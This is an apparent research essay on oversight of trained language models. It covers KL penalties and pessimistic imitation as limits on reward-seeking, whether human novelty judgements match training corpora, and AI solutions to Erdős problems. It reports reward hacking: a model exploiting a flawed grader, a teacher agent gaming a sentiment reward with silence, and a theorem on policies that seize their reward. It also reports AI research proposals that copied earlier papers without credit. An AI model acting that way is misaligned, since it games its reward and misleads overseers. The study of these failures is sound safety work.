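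The less probable a tactic is under the reference model, the more reward it needs to overcome the penalty. Lambert derives that the best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by *e* to the power of reward/β, then rescales the results to add up to 1. To raise the tactic's probability from 0.3 to 0.9, its reward has to exceed that of the alternatives by about 3β. If the tactic starts at 0.00003, the difference has to be about 12.6β, roughly four times as much.

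The penalty can also be high for outputs that everyone expects. If developers train a model to end each medical answer with a notice that isn't on any web page, they know the model will add the notice, but the base model would have given it almost no probability.

Unlike a quantilizer, a KL penalty limits an average, so it can allow a very large change in the probability of one rare output. The harmful plan's probability could rise from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, ten times the quantilizer's limit for *f* = 0.01, while adding only 0.09 bits to the KL divergence. If the reward overrates the plan by enough, the gain in reward will outweigh the penalty. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) cites work by Kwa and colleagues, which found that the penalty can fail when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few outputs are enormously overrated.

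Developers can raise β, the weight on the KL penalty, but that also prevents useful changes. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model trained without a penalty exploited a flawed grader 49.8 per cent of the time under one prompt. A heavier KL penalty suppressed the cheating but also limited learning, holding accuracy to within three points of the untrained base model's. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reports a similar problem with a related penalty. When the best policy was far from the reference policy, often no penalty strength stopped the hacking while still allowing the improvement.

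Many developers have now dropped the penalty. Lambert reports that the 2026 recipes for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3 leave it out, and that his own team did the same for a terminal-using agent. In their tests, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward. One reason he gives for dropping it is that automatic checks, such as whether a program runs, are much harder to exploit than a learned model of human preferences. He also cites evidence that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions fairly close to the original model even without a penalty. But the training objective for these systems has no explicit term that keeps them near human text.

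### When the situation itself is new

Staying close to a reference model is also a weaker safeguard when that model only approximates the people whom developers trust. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024), by Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, begins with a simple case. Suppose people never do a certain thing, but the reference model gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000 because it has too little data to rule it out, and a trained model then does it once in 1,000 times. The trained model has not diverged from the reference model, and the reference model's error adds only 0.0014 bits to its average surprisal when predicting people. But the divergence from the trained model to people is infinite, because the probability that people do it is zero. Although pre-training makes the reference model good at predicting people, a model close to it is not guaranteed to be close to people.

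Their main theorem shows how far a reward-seeking system could exploit this. It concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computer program that could predict what people do next. A program that is *n* bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so simpler explanations start with more weight. Programs then gain weight if they predict the incoming data well. No real computer can run this method, called Solomonoff induction, in full.

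Now suppose an event occurs for the first time, and a short program can recognize it. For every program in the mixture, there is a longer variant that makes the same predictions until the event and then predicts actions that earn nearly the highest possible reward. If the variant is Δ bits longer, it starts with 2<sup>−Δ</sup> times the weight of the original, and this ratio stays the same until the event because the two programs make the same predictions. Once the event happens, the variants together hold at least 2<sup>−Δ</sup> of the total weight, so the imitator gives any sequence of actions at least 2<sup>−Δ</sup> times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it. Switching to that policy therefore adds at most Δ bits of divergence, even if no human would ever behave that way.

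Δ is roughly the length of the code needed to recognize the event, define the reward and search for a good policy, plus a number that determines when the search can stop. That could easily be thousands of bits, far more than the 15 bits for the clock tactic. But Δ is counted only once, however many actions the system takes. If Δ were 5,000 bits and the system then took ten million actions, Δ would average 0.0005 bits per action.

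More training data helps very little, because there are always simple events that haven't happened yet. An event can be as simple as reaching a particular time step, and a few symbols can specify even an enormous time step. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, whose developers keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite having enormous datasets.

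In this case, novelty relative to the training data directly weakens the protection. Even overseers who had memorized the whole corpus would have the same problem, because it contains no record of what people do after the event. With the clock tactic, the corpus contains plenty of evidence, but the overseers haven't read it.

The theorem shows that some policy earns nearly the highest reward with little divergence. This is dangerous only if such a policy would be harmful, for example because the surest way to get a high reward is to seize control of the reward. The system must also be capable enough to find the policy, and the limit must allow a divergence of Δ over the system's whole lifetime. If developers instead set a much smaller limit for each short conversation, the theorem would not show that the policy could stay within that limit.

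All of this is consistent with Cohen and Hutter's argument about pure imitators. An imitator that gives a non-human policy a weight of 2<sup>−Δ</sup> will almost never follow it. Reinforcement learning creates the danger by searching for the behavior that earns the most reward and making it common.

### The silent teacher

To test whether something similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues experimented with Mixtral, an openly available base model. An agent wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation and Mixtral wrote the student's. Another program scored each student reply from 0 to 1 for how positive it sounded, and the agent learned to maximize the total score over 256 tokens. With an ordinary fixed penalty, the agent either found a high-scoring strategy and then ignored the penalty, or never learned anything. The researchers therefore gave the agent a divergence budget of 10 or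 20 nats (about 14.4 or 28.9 bits) for the whole conversation.

An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half a point. With the larger budget, the teacher learned to say nothing, the student said nothing back, and the half-points accumulated. The teacher used much of its budget on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so continuing took very little of the budget. With the smaller budget, the teacher managed this strategy only some of the time.

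Ten nats correspond to about one chance in 22,000. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 training conversations has a teacher who repeatedly does not reply to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the agent diverged further from human behaviour than from the model meant to approximate it.

The researchers also had GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, compare the transcripts. It preferred the untrained model's teacher to the 20-nat agent 89 per cent of the time, and rated the untrained teacher as more complex or unpredictable 96 per cent of the time. So the trained teacher was easier to predict after seeing it at work, though someone who rewards cheerful students would not intend the teacher to stay silent.

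When the researchers doubled the length of the conversation without increasing the total budget, silence did not become less frequent, and with the 20-nat budget it became more frequent. A low average divergence per token therefore offers little reassurance in a long conversation.

The experiment supports only part of the theory. In the proof, the policy is simple because it comes from a short search for high reward, whereas silence is simple regardless of how it is found. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not verify this step, and that both Mixtral and the training method were too weak to test the theorem directly.

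In an online discussion of Cohen and colleagues' paper, readers disagreed about how much this weakens the case for imitation as a safeguard. One argued that a developer who can extend past rewards to a new situation can probably extend "normal behaviour" to it as well. Another replied that rewards extend further, since one could sensibly reward a system for curing malaria even if it took steps that no person would have taken, so keeping to normal behaviour would rule out some useful methods. Another comment compared the result to adversarial images, which differ only slightly from a real picture but fool a classifier, and suggested checking whether outputs look normal in summary as well as token by token.

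### Don't do anything I might not do

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ideal imitator with a pessimistic one, based on *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022). A pessimistic imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the human demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If three plausible models give an action probabilities of 0.001, 0.0001 and zero, the imitator gives it zero, and no policy with a finite divergence from the imitator can take it. The action probabilities may then add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a human for help.

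If the true model of the demonstrator is in the set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does, so a limit on divergence from the imitator is at least as strict as the same limit on divergence from the human. The requests for help become rarer over time, but nobody knows how to run the method efficiently. Cohen and colleagues suggest approximating it with a collection of separately trained models. They hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because all the models might miss the same possibility.

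Researchers have used similar ideas in ordinary training. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) train several models on separate parts of the data and combine them to favour outputs on which the models agree. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) applies pessimism to the reward instead. A KL penalty greatly improved training with an ordinary reward model but made it worse with a pessimistic one.

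A system that is too pessimistic can become unable to act, because it can always find a plausible way for any action to end badly. The post *Safety cases for Pessimism* suggests being pessimistic only about selected questions, such as whether the system is lying, and argues that a system that does too little at least fails gracefully.

Even a perfect pessimistic imitator would follow what its demonstrators do, which may differ from what its overseers expect. If the demonstrators are clock restorers, every plausible model gives the clock tactic a probability of about 0.3, and so does the imitator. The system can then use the tactic without violating the guarantee, and an overseer who has never worked with clocks will be as surprised as before.

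## Do human judgements of novelty match what the corpus contains?

Some developers publish the text on which they trained a model, so researchers can check whether an output has a close counterpart there and compare the result with people's judgements of its novelty. In the studies so far, the two agree only loosely, so an overseer's surprise may not be a good sign that a model has departed from its training data. Readers find nothing new in most phrases that a corpus lacks, and specialists have given good marks for novelty to ideas that were already in print.

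### Counting word sequences

In *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021), McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues looked for novel word sequences in text generated by four language models, including OpenAI's GPT-2. They had each model continue a thousand passages, then checked every sequence of two words, three words and so on. A sequence counted as novel if it appeared neither in the training text nor earlier in the same document. People also reuse phrases, so the researchers did the same count for the human-written continuation of each passage.

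Short sequences from the models were less novel than human ones. In models trained on 103 million words of Wikipedia, 2 to 3 per cent of two-word sequences were new, compared with 6 per cent in the human text. For three-word sequences, the figures were 17 to 22 per cent for the models and 31 per cent for the human text. Beyond six words, the models' sequences were more novel than the human ones, and almost all of them were new. But GPT-2 reproduced some training passages of more than 1,000 words.

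McCoy and colleagues point out that a model that wrote random nonsense would score very well on this measure. So would a model that paraphrased one entire web page, because it would change the words but keep the ideas.

Newer tools run this kind of search over trillions of tokens and give a graded score. For each word in an expression, the software finds the longest stretch of preceding words that occurs in the corpus, then calculates how often that word follows it there. An expression scores high if its words rarely follow those stretches. The score is roughly the expression's surprisal under *p*, estimated from corpus counts.

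### Measuring distance in meaning

*LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity* (Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) deals with paraphrase by comparing meanings instead of words. It uses an embedding model, which turns each passage into a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. An output counts as novel if its list is very different from that of every passage in the training corpus.

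They applied this to SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small models with public training data:

1. They divided the corpus into overlapping passages of 512 tokens and computed the numbers for each.
2. For each output, they retrieved the 100 nearest passages.
3. A second program compared pieces of the output with those passages more finely and kept the highest similarity.
4. They divided the result by the typical similarity of human text that was not in the corpus.

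The last step is necessary because language is repetitive, and even new human writing resembles something in a large corpus. A score of 1 means an output is as close to the corpus as new human writing, and a higher score means the output is less novel.

Two of the examples show that an answer can be novel on this measure without being surprising. When asked what happens if you swallow gum, a SmolLM2 base model answered that it isn't harmful, which scored 4.88. A version trained to follow instructions warned that gum can block the digestive system, which scored 0.51. The lower score means the warning is much more novel, but many people heard it as children. When asked how many people were in its family, the instruction-trained version replied that as an AI it had no personal experiences, which scored 0.52. That answer was new to the pre-training corpus, but no developer would be surprised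 by it, because developers train models to give it.

Davydov and colleagues also compared their measure with one person's judgement. For each of the 149 questions that both of these models had answered correctly, the person picked the more novel or creative answer without knowing which model had written which. The choice matched the measure in 124 cases (83 per cent), compared with about half expected from guessing.

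This support is weaker than it sounds, because Davydov and colleagues chose these two models for the large difference the measure predicted between them, so the pairs were probably easier than most. In the published examples, the instruction-trained answers are also longer and more detailed, and a person who preferred detail might have scored about as well. The researchers warn that the two notions of novelty are "fundamentally different" and may not agree for other models or subjects. Nonsense can also count as novel, since it resembles nothing in the corpus. When the researchers read 50 unprompted outputs from each of four models, they discarded between zero and eight from each as incoherent.

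### What professional writers noticed

In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 26 professional writers to read short passages of fiction closely. In the main study, half the passages came from the *New Yorker* and half from OLMo and OLMo-2, two models with public corpora of 2.6 and 4.2 trillion tokens. For each selected expression, the writers said whether it made sense on its own, whether it fitted the passage, and whether it was unusual, surprising or otherwise original. An expression counted as creative only if it passed all three tests.

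The study produced 8,618 annotations. Expressions with higher corpus novelty, measured by the graded word-sequence count, were more likely to be judged creative, and the odds roughly doubled with each standard deviation. But among expressions in the top quarter for corpus novelty, about 91 per cent of the annotations did not call the expression creative. A writer objected that one of OLMo-2's high-scoring expressions, "each word spoken a thread in the slow weaving of trust", mixed its metaphors. A quarter of the expressions judged creative had below-average corpus novelty. For example, a writer admired "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers", which is made of quite common word sequences.

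Most of the phrases that were rare or absent in the corpus didn't strike the writers as new. "Creative" also required sense and fit, but the study's other figures suggest that these requirements explain little of the 91 per cent. The writers called an expression novel in about 7 per cent of annotations, or some 600 times. Only 3 per cent of those failed the test of sense and 5 per cent the test of fit, which is at most about 50 annotations. Even if all of them belonged to the top quarter, which had 3,928 annotations, dropping the two requirements would only lower the 91 per cent to about 90.

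The writers also disagreed about which expressions were novel. Three or four of them read each expression, and at least one called it novel in 589 of 2,783 cases, or 21 per cent. That figure would have been 7 per cent if they had always agreed, and about 20 per cent if each had independently picked 7 per cent. Saakyan and colleagues report an agreement score of 0.78, using a version better suited to rare answers, but by my calculation from the formula, independent choices would score about 0.74.

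Ono Filho (2026), in *Interrupting the Loop*, studied the same gap by changing how the model generates text, using a sampling method that favours less probable words. The method roughly doubled the share of four-word sequences that were new to OLMo-2's corpus, but the tests detected no increase in the novelty of the ideas compared with ordinary sampling.

### Metaphors and larger models

Momen and colleagues measured how surprisal relates to metaphor novelty. Their largest dataset had 15,155 metaphorical words from real texts, which crowd workers had rated by picking the most and least novel in groups of four. The best correlation between surprisal and these ratings was 0.42, or 0.50 when the model could also use the words after the metaphor. Even at 0.50, surprisal accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the ratings.

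The smallest version of GPT-2 gave the best match, and within each family of models the correlation fell as size increased. If we draw one novel and one conventional metaphor at random from these texts, the novel one has the higher surprisal 82 per cent of the time under the smallest GPT-2, and 74 per cent of the time under the largest model tested, Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters. On a set of sentences that linguists had constructed for an experiment, the figure instead rose with model size, from 64 per cent to 75.

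Momen and colleagues think word frequency may explain the difference. Ratings of metaphors in real texts tend to follow the word's rarity, and earlier research suggests that larger models come to expect rare words in a way that people don't. The constructed sentences remove this effect because they use the same word in both a conventional and a novel metaphor.

If that explanation is right, it fits with the fact that rare words appear much more often in a model's training data than in a person's reading. Larger models usually predict text better, so on real texts a closer approximation to *p* matched people's judgements of novelty less well.

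### Rating research proposals

Failing to notice that a phrase is new does an overseer little harm. Mistaking something established for an invention is more serious, because the overseer won't realise that people already know the method and may know what it does. Research proposals provide the best evidence on this because their readers are specialists.

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) paid 49 researchers to write one proposal each on new ways of prompting language models. For comparison, a program built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet retrieved related papers and generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic. Only about 200 per topic remained after it removed duplicates, and it expanded and ranked those. A language model then rewrote all the proposals in one style to hide who had written them.

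Seventy-nine researchers reviewed the proposals without knowing their origin. On a scale from 1 to 10, they rated the AI proposals 5.64 for novelty on average and the human ones 4.84. The human proposals may not have been the writers' best work, because 37 of the 49 writers thought of their idea on the spot. Reviewers also noted that the human ideas tended to build on known techniques, which presumably made it easier to see what earlier work they came from.

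Si and colleagues' reviewers spent about 32 minutes on each review. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026), which presents a benchmark of 1,381 research ideas with expert judgements, says that judging novelty by hand requires a comprehensive review of previous work. In 80 of the 298 reviews, reviewers linked to earlier papers to argue that an idea was not new. Others could only report their own experience. One described an idea as "one that I have not heard of before", which depends on what the reviewer had read as well as on the idea.

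### Looking for the source

In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) instead told 13 experts to presume that AI-written research documents were plagiarized and to search for the sources. The 50 documents were 36 new proposals that Gupta and Pruthi generated with Si and colleagues' code, four example proposals that Si and colleagues had published, and ten papers from another system, the AI Scientist.

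The experts scored each document from 1 to 5. A 5 meant that its method matched one or two earlier papers step by step, and a 4 meant that a large part of it combined two or three earlier papers without credit. Gupta and Pruthi then emailed the researchers who wrote the supposed source papers and adjusted the scores based on their replies. Twelve documents, or 24 per cent, kept a score of 4 or 5. The total rises to 18, or 36 per cent, if the cases where they could not reach those researchers are included.

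One of the twelve, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", proposed a way to estimate how confident a language model is in its answers. Si and colleagues' reviewers had given it an average overall score of 6, above the AI average of 4.85. Gupta and Pruthi's experts matched its method part by part to a 2023 paper, whose authors confirmed the match. The proposal's "resonance graph" corresponded to the paper's weighted adjacency matrix, a table of how strongly items are connected.

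Fifty documents are a small sample. Even if they had been drawn at random, the true rate behind the 24 per cent could plausibly lie anywhere from about 14 to 37 per cent. The sample was not random, because Gupta and Pruthi recruited experts through their own networks and let them choose three proposals out of five. People who presume plagiarism may also see too much of it, and in four cases the source papers' authors lowered the score by two points or more. But the experts had limited time and may have missed some sources.

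The experts also didn't examine any human-written proposals, so the study can't show that AI proposals borrow more than human ones. A match with a published paper also doesn't prove that the model drew on its training data, because the program put the abstracts of retrieved papers into its prompts. This makes no difference to the reviewers, since the method was already published either way. Mathematicians have similarly found that some AI proofs already existed in older papers.

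Despite these limits, the "Semantic Resonance" case is hard to dismiss. One group of specialists thought the text was a good new idea, while another group, who knew what to look for and had a reason to look, thought the same text reworded a known paper.

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, found that ratings can also change when readers see more of the work. They had 43 researchers carry out proposals from the earlier study, spending about 100 hours on each, and asked reviewers to score the resulting papers. The average novelty score for the AI ideas fell from 5.78 to 4.73, while the score for the human ideas stayed at 4.9, although the core methods had not changed. The fall doesn't show that the reviewers had recognized earlier work, because they hadn't been told to look for sources and they took many more factors into account.

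### Why a missing match proves little

*PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for AI peer reviewers, notes that any search that finds no close match supports a claim that work is new, while showing that it is not new requires a particular earlier paper. This asymmetry also affects human reviewers, so a reader who knows little of the literature will tend to judge more work to be new.

A reviewer's judgement that a proposal is new can be weak evidence that it has no precedent. If 24 per cent of proposals have a close precedent and a reviewer recognizes one precedent in five, then 20 per cent of the proposals that the reviewer considers new still have one. A search that finds four precedents in five would lower that figure to 6 per cent. The recognition rates are invented, but the calculation applies to any reader whose knowledge has gaps.

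Some researchers still rely on human judgements of novelty. *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines* (2026) treats novelty scores from six experts, along with other evidence, as a sign that newer systems plagiarize less, although the study included no automated similarity checks.

Novelty ratings are only indirect evidence about an overseer's forecast *q*, because readers give them after seeing the output.

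### Can software find the precedent?

Gupta and Pruthi also tested whether software could identify copying in place of the experts. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, disguise 480 published papers as new proposals, then measured how often various detectors identified the copying. They tried the last two detectors in the table on only 36 proposals.

| Detector | Copied proposals identified |
|---|---|
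| Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o, given the source paper | 89% |
| GPT-4o with an academic search engine | 69% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with an academic search engine | 51% |
| GPT-4o from memory | 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet from memory | 1% |
| OpenScholar, a search system covering 45 million papers | 0% |
| Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker | 0% |

The models usually detected the resemblance when given both documents. Finding the right paper among millions was harder, particularly when the copy used different terms. GPT-4o probably did better from memory because it had written the disguised versions itself. Real cases are likely to be harder, because each of these proposals was deliberately copied from a single paper. Si and colleagues' program already included a search-engine check, which discarded only about 1 per cent of proposals. Every document that the experts scored 5 had passed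 a check of this kind.

Overseers can't settle whether an output is new just by asking a language model, even though the model has processed far more text than any reviewer. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026) tested AI judges on research questions written by models. The judges consistently rated the questions as highly novel, but human experts disagreed. The judges also tended to miss that many of the questions were narrow or tied closely to a source, unless the researchers tested for this explicitly. Evidently, a model trained on a paper may still fail to identify it from a reworded version.

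## What do AI solutions to Erdős problems show about surprise and prior knowledge?

Mathematicians usually agree on whether a proof is correct, so it should be easier in mathematics to judge a result's novelty separately from its correctness. The best-documented cases are problems posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996. AI systems have answered many of them since late 2025. Some answers surprised experts but turned out to be decades old, while others were new.

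### What "open" means

Most of this work relies on erdosproblems.com, a database that the mathematician Thomas Bloom launched in 2023. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, Bloom found it hard to keep track of which problems people had solved or forgotten. Erdős had scattered his questions over more than 1,000 papers, so Bloom collected them and labelled each one solved or open. When the article appeared, the database listed 565 solved problems and 652 open ones.

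*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) quotes an explanation that labelling an Erdős problem "open" roughly means at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and didn't find one. As with the research proposals, failing to find earlier work is only weak evidence that none exists.

### The solutions that ChatGPT looked up

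In October 2025, the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney was browsing the database and thought that Problem 339 looked too easy to be open. *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math* (Howlett, 2026) reports that he entered the problem into ChatGPT, which he had been using to search the literature, and got a reference to a published solution. He and Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to locate solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another eleven.

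Kevin Weil, then an executive at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, the solutions were already in the literature, and rival AI researchers mocked the announcement.

ChatGPT found these papers by searching, which can return papers that were never in the training corpus, so the episode does not show that the model had memorized them in training. It is better evidence that mathematicians can be unaware of published solutions in their own field. Bloom probably knew the status of Erdős's problems as well as anyone, and he had still listed ten solved problems as open.

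Other cases suggest how specialists can lose track of a solution. Feng and colleagues report that an offhand remark in a 1981 paper answers Problem 1089, although the paper's authors seemed unaware of this. Problem 707 has a counterexample that Marshall Hall published in 1947, decades before Erdős posed the problem. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, announced an AI solution to Problem 333 that he believed was the first of its kind. Quanta Magazine reports that another user pointed out a few hours later that Erdős himself had settled the problem in a 1977 paper.

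### Google DeepMind's 700 problems

In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a mathematics agent built on its Gemini Deep Think model, on all 700 problems that the database then listed as open. Aletheia includes a checker that rejects proposed solutions it finds faulty. Mathematicians graded the 212 responses that passed this check.

Of the 212 AI solutions, 12 were set aside as ambiguous. Of the other 200, 137 were fundamentally wrong and 63 were technically correct. But 50 of the 63 answered a question Erdős had not meant to ask, often because a loosely worded statement or an ambiguous term made the problem trivial. The other 13 solved the intended problems.

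| Feng and colleagues' classification | Problems |
|---|---|
| Aletheia solved all or part of the problem, and the team found no earlier solution | 5 |
| Aletheia worked out a solution, and the team later found one in the literature | 3 |
| Aletheia identified a published solution | 5 |

Aletheia therefore worked out eight solutions itself, but at least three of those problems already had a solution. More of the eight may have been solved before. The team's count of novel solutions fell from nine to five as they searched further and consulted outside experts. Feng and colleagues attribute the drop to discoveries in the literature, not to mathematical errors. Quanta Magazine and Liu's *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) later put the count of novel solutions at four.

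The team spent the longest on the last stage of the work, looking for earlier solutions and checking the intended meaning of each problem. Reading a proof is enough to check that it is correct, but not that it is new. An earlier solution may be a special case of a broader theorem that was published without any mention of Erdős. Easy results are especially hard to trace because people often leave them unpublished or don't give them their own paper.

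The five apparently novel solutions are modest. Problem 654 is whether, among *n* points in the plane with no four on a circle, some point must have almost *n* different distances to the others. Aletheia showed that it need not, by placing all the points on two perpendicular lines in mirror-image pairs. A point on one line is equally far from both members of a pair on the other, so the *n*/2 points there give it only *n*/4 different distances, and its total is at most about 3*n*/4. The coordinates are powers of 2 on one line and powers of 3 on the other, which keeps any four points from lying on a circle.

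Feng and colleagues judge that none of the five solutions would merit a research paper on its own, and that the right expert could easily have found any of them. They think it highly plausible that all five were found years ago but never published. If so, some people already knew these solutions even though they were new to the corpus.

### "Subconscious plagiarism"

Aletheia may have reasoned its way to the three rediscovered solutions or absorbed them in training. The team read its reasoning logs and found no sign that it had taken them directly from the published versions. But the solutions could still have come from training, because training can affect what a model writes without leaving any trace in its reasoning. Feng and colleagues use the term "subconscious plagiarism" for the risk that an AI system reproduces knowledge from its training without attributing it.

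Aletheia found a simple counterexample to Erdős Problem 397, and GPT-5.2 Pro, an OpenAI model, later found the same one with the help of Aristotle, a proof tool. People then noticed that the problem was a variant of one from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Both systems may have learned the trick from text about the contest, or they may have found the same counterexample because it is simple. An overseer can't tell which from reading the output, because it looks the same either way.

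The distinction matters more for understanding how the models work than for judging surprise. As with the plagiarised research proposals, the experts didn't know that somebody had already had the idea.

### A familiar formula in an unfamiliar place

In April 2026, Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, gave Problem 1196 to GPT-5.4 Pro and got a solution from a single prompt. Experts had worked seriously on the problem. It concerns *primitive sets*, sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another, such as {4, 6, 9}. A set's total is the sum of 1/(*a* log *a*) over every number *a* in it. The primes have the highest possible total, about 1.64. Erdős and two colleagues conjectured in the 1960s that if all the numbers in a set are very large, its total can't be much more than 1. The best proven limit was about 1.4.

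*Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) developed the model's output into a general method. The method starts from a basic formula about the prime factors of a number. Each divisor of *n* that is a prime or a power of a prime gets a weight equal to the logarithm of that prime, and these weights add up to log *n*. For 12, the divisors are 2, 4 and 3, with weights log 2, log 2 and log 3, which add up to log 12.

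If we divide each weight by log *n*, the results add up to 1, so we can treat them as probabilities. Starting from 12, we divide by 2 with probability 0.28, by 4 with probability 0.28, or by 3 with probability 0.44, then repeat with the result. Reversing this random walk gives a chain that climbs from 1, in which each number divides the next. The chain passes through a large number *a* with probability very close to 1/(*a* log *a*), which is the number's score. No member of a primitive set divides another, so a chain can contain at most one of them. The members' probabilities therefore add up to at most 1, so their scores can't add up to much more than 1.

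The formula was not new. According to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, it was well known in related areas, but nobody had thought to apply it to this kind of question. Alexeev and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, say that researchers seem to have overlooked the method since Erdős's first paper on the subject in 1935. Tao told the magazine that everyone who worked on the problem had started with the same standard moves. In hindsight, much of the earlier work amounted to always dividing by the largest prime factor, and the conjectured bound is false for the kind of set that naturally goes with that choice.

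So the application was new but relied mainly on an old formula, which makes it hard to say how typical the output was. The formula is common in writing about prime numbers but was apparently absent from writing about primitive sets. A model that closely imitated specialists on primitive sets would have started with their standard methods and probably got stuck where they did.

Experts were surprised partly by how easy the problem was. Tao suggested that people had had "some kind of mental block". Alexeev and colleagues have since used the method, partly with further help from AI, to settle another conjecture, made by Erdős and his colleagues in 1966, and to shorten the proof that the primes have the highest score. However, the model's original write-up was poor, and experts had to work out what it meant.

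### The unit distance problem

A month later, an internal OpenAI model answered a much more famous question, which Erdős had asked in 1946: if we place *n* points in the plane, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? A square grid gives many such pairs if we choose its spacing well. In a large grid, a typical point has 12 others exactly 5 steps away: 4 along its row and column, and 8 diagonally, because 3² + 4² = 5². We can shrink the grid so that those 5 steps equal one unit. Erdős used larger distances, with points in more directions, to show that the number of pairs can grow slightly faster than *n*. He conjectured that it can't grow as fast as *n*<sup>1+ε</sup> for any fixed positive ε.

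The model found arrangements of points in which the number of unit distances does grow that fast. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified proof in which ε is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Any positive ε, however small, refutes the conjecture.

The points of a square grid correspond to the numbers *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. The counterexample uses richer number systems of the same general kind, called number fields. It takes a sequence of fields of increasing *degree*, roughly the number of coordinates needed to describe an element, and projects the resulting points onto the plane.

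Alon and colleagues traced most parts of the proof to earlier work. Golod and Shafarevich had shown how to build suitable sequences of fields, and later mathematicians had proved stronger results about them than the proof needed. Coding theorists had used similar sequences to construct efficient codes. One step resembles a counting argument by Ellenberg and Venkatesh. But Alon and colleagues do describe letting the degree grow without limit in this problem as novel.

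Compared with the proof for Problem 1196, this one used tools from more distant areas of mathematics and had to combine several of them. Both the application of the tools and the proof as a whole were new. Arul Shankar, one of the nine mathematicians who wrote the remarks, considers the result evidence that AI models can have original ideas.

### Where the surprise came from

The same nine mathematicians each described their reactions, which show what surprised them. Timothy Gowers had thought a little about the problem but had never thought of trying to disprove the conjecture. He proposes measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. The first hint here would be "look for a counterexample". Gowers argues that this hint should count for more than the one bit needed to choose between looking for a proof and looking for a counterexample,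 because experts thought the conjecture was true. If an expert gave the conjecture a 5 per cent chance of being false, for instance, the hint would carry 4.3 bits.

Gowers suspects that the rest of the hints would be fairly short, because many of the ideas were already in the literature. If he is right, the experts' surprise came largely from a mistaken belief about the conjecture. Shankar notes that most of the model's recorded reasoning was an attempt to build a counterexample, which was the unpopular side of the question.

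Bloom's surprise lessened as he learned more about the result, although the output itself stayed the same. He was very surprised to hear of it, but less so when he learned that it was a counterexample rather than a proof of the conjecture, which he says would have been "truly incredible". He was less surprised again when he saw that it generalized Erdős's own grid.

Bloom also explains why people had missed it. A mathematician would have had to spend a long time on the problem, try seriously to disprove the conjecture, believe that other number fields were worth exploring, and know the relevant theory well. If one mathematician in ten met each condition, and the conditions were independent, only one in 10,000 would meet all four. The third belief would have been especially hard to sustain, because early attempts would have shown no sign of progress. Will Sawin shows that replacing the grid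 with any single number field gives the same bound that Erdős had. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample and considered letting the number field's degree grow, but found this daunting.

Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the nine of them would have found a counterexample if they had spent as much time looking for one as they did studying the AI's. But nobody had a reason to assemble such a group before the AI result. Her claim is hard to test, and Tsimerman warns that it is always tempting to call a finished proof obvious. Besides mistaking old results for new ones, experts may therefore undervalue a new result because they recognize its parts.

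Wood also points out the AI's paper does not properly credit closely related earlier work. When a human author leaves out such references, mathematicians assume the author didn't know the work and had the ideas independently. They can't assume this about a model that has probably processed most of the relevant papers.

### A new construction

The strongest example of novelty comes from outside Erdős's problems. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture. Many optimization problems have a standard method for finding approximate answers. The conjecture implies that doing even slightly better is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method (Aaronson, 2026, *The Mathocalypse*).

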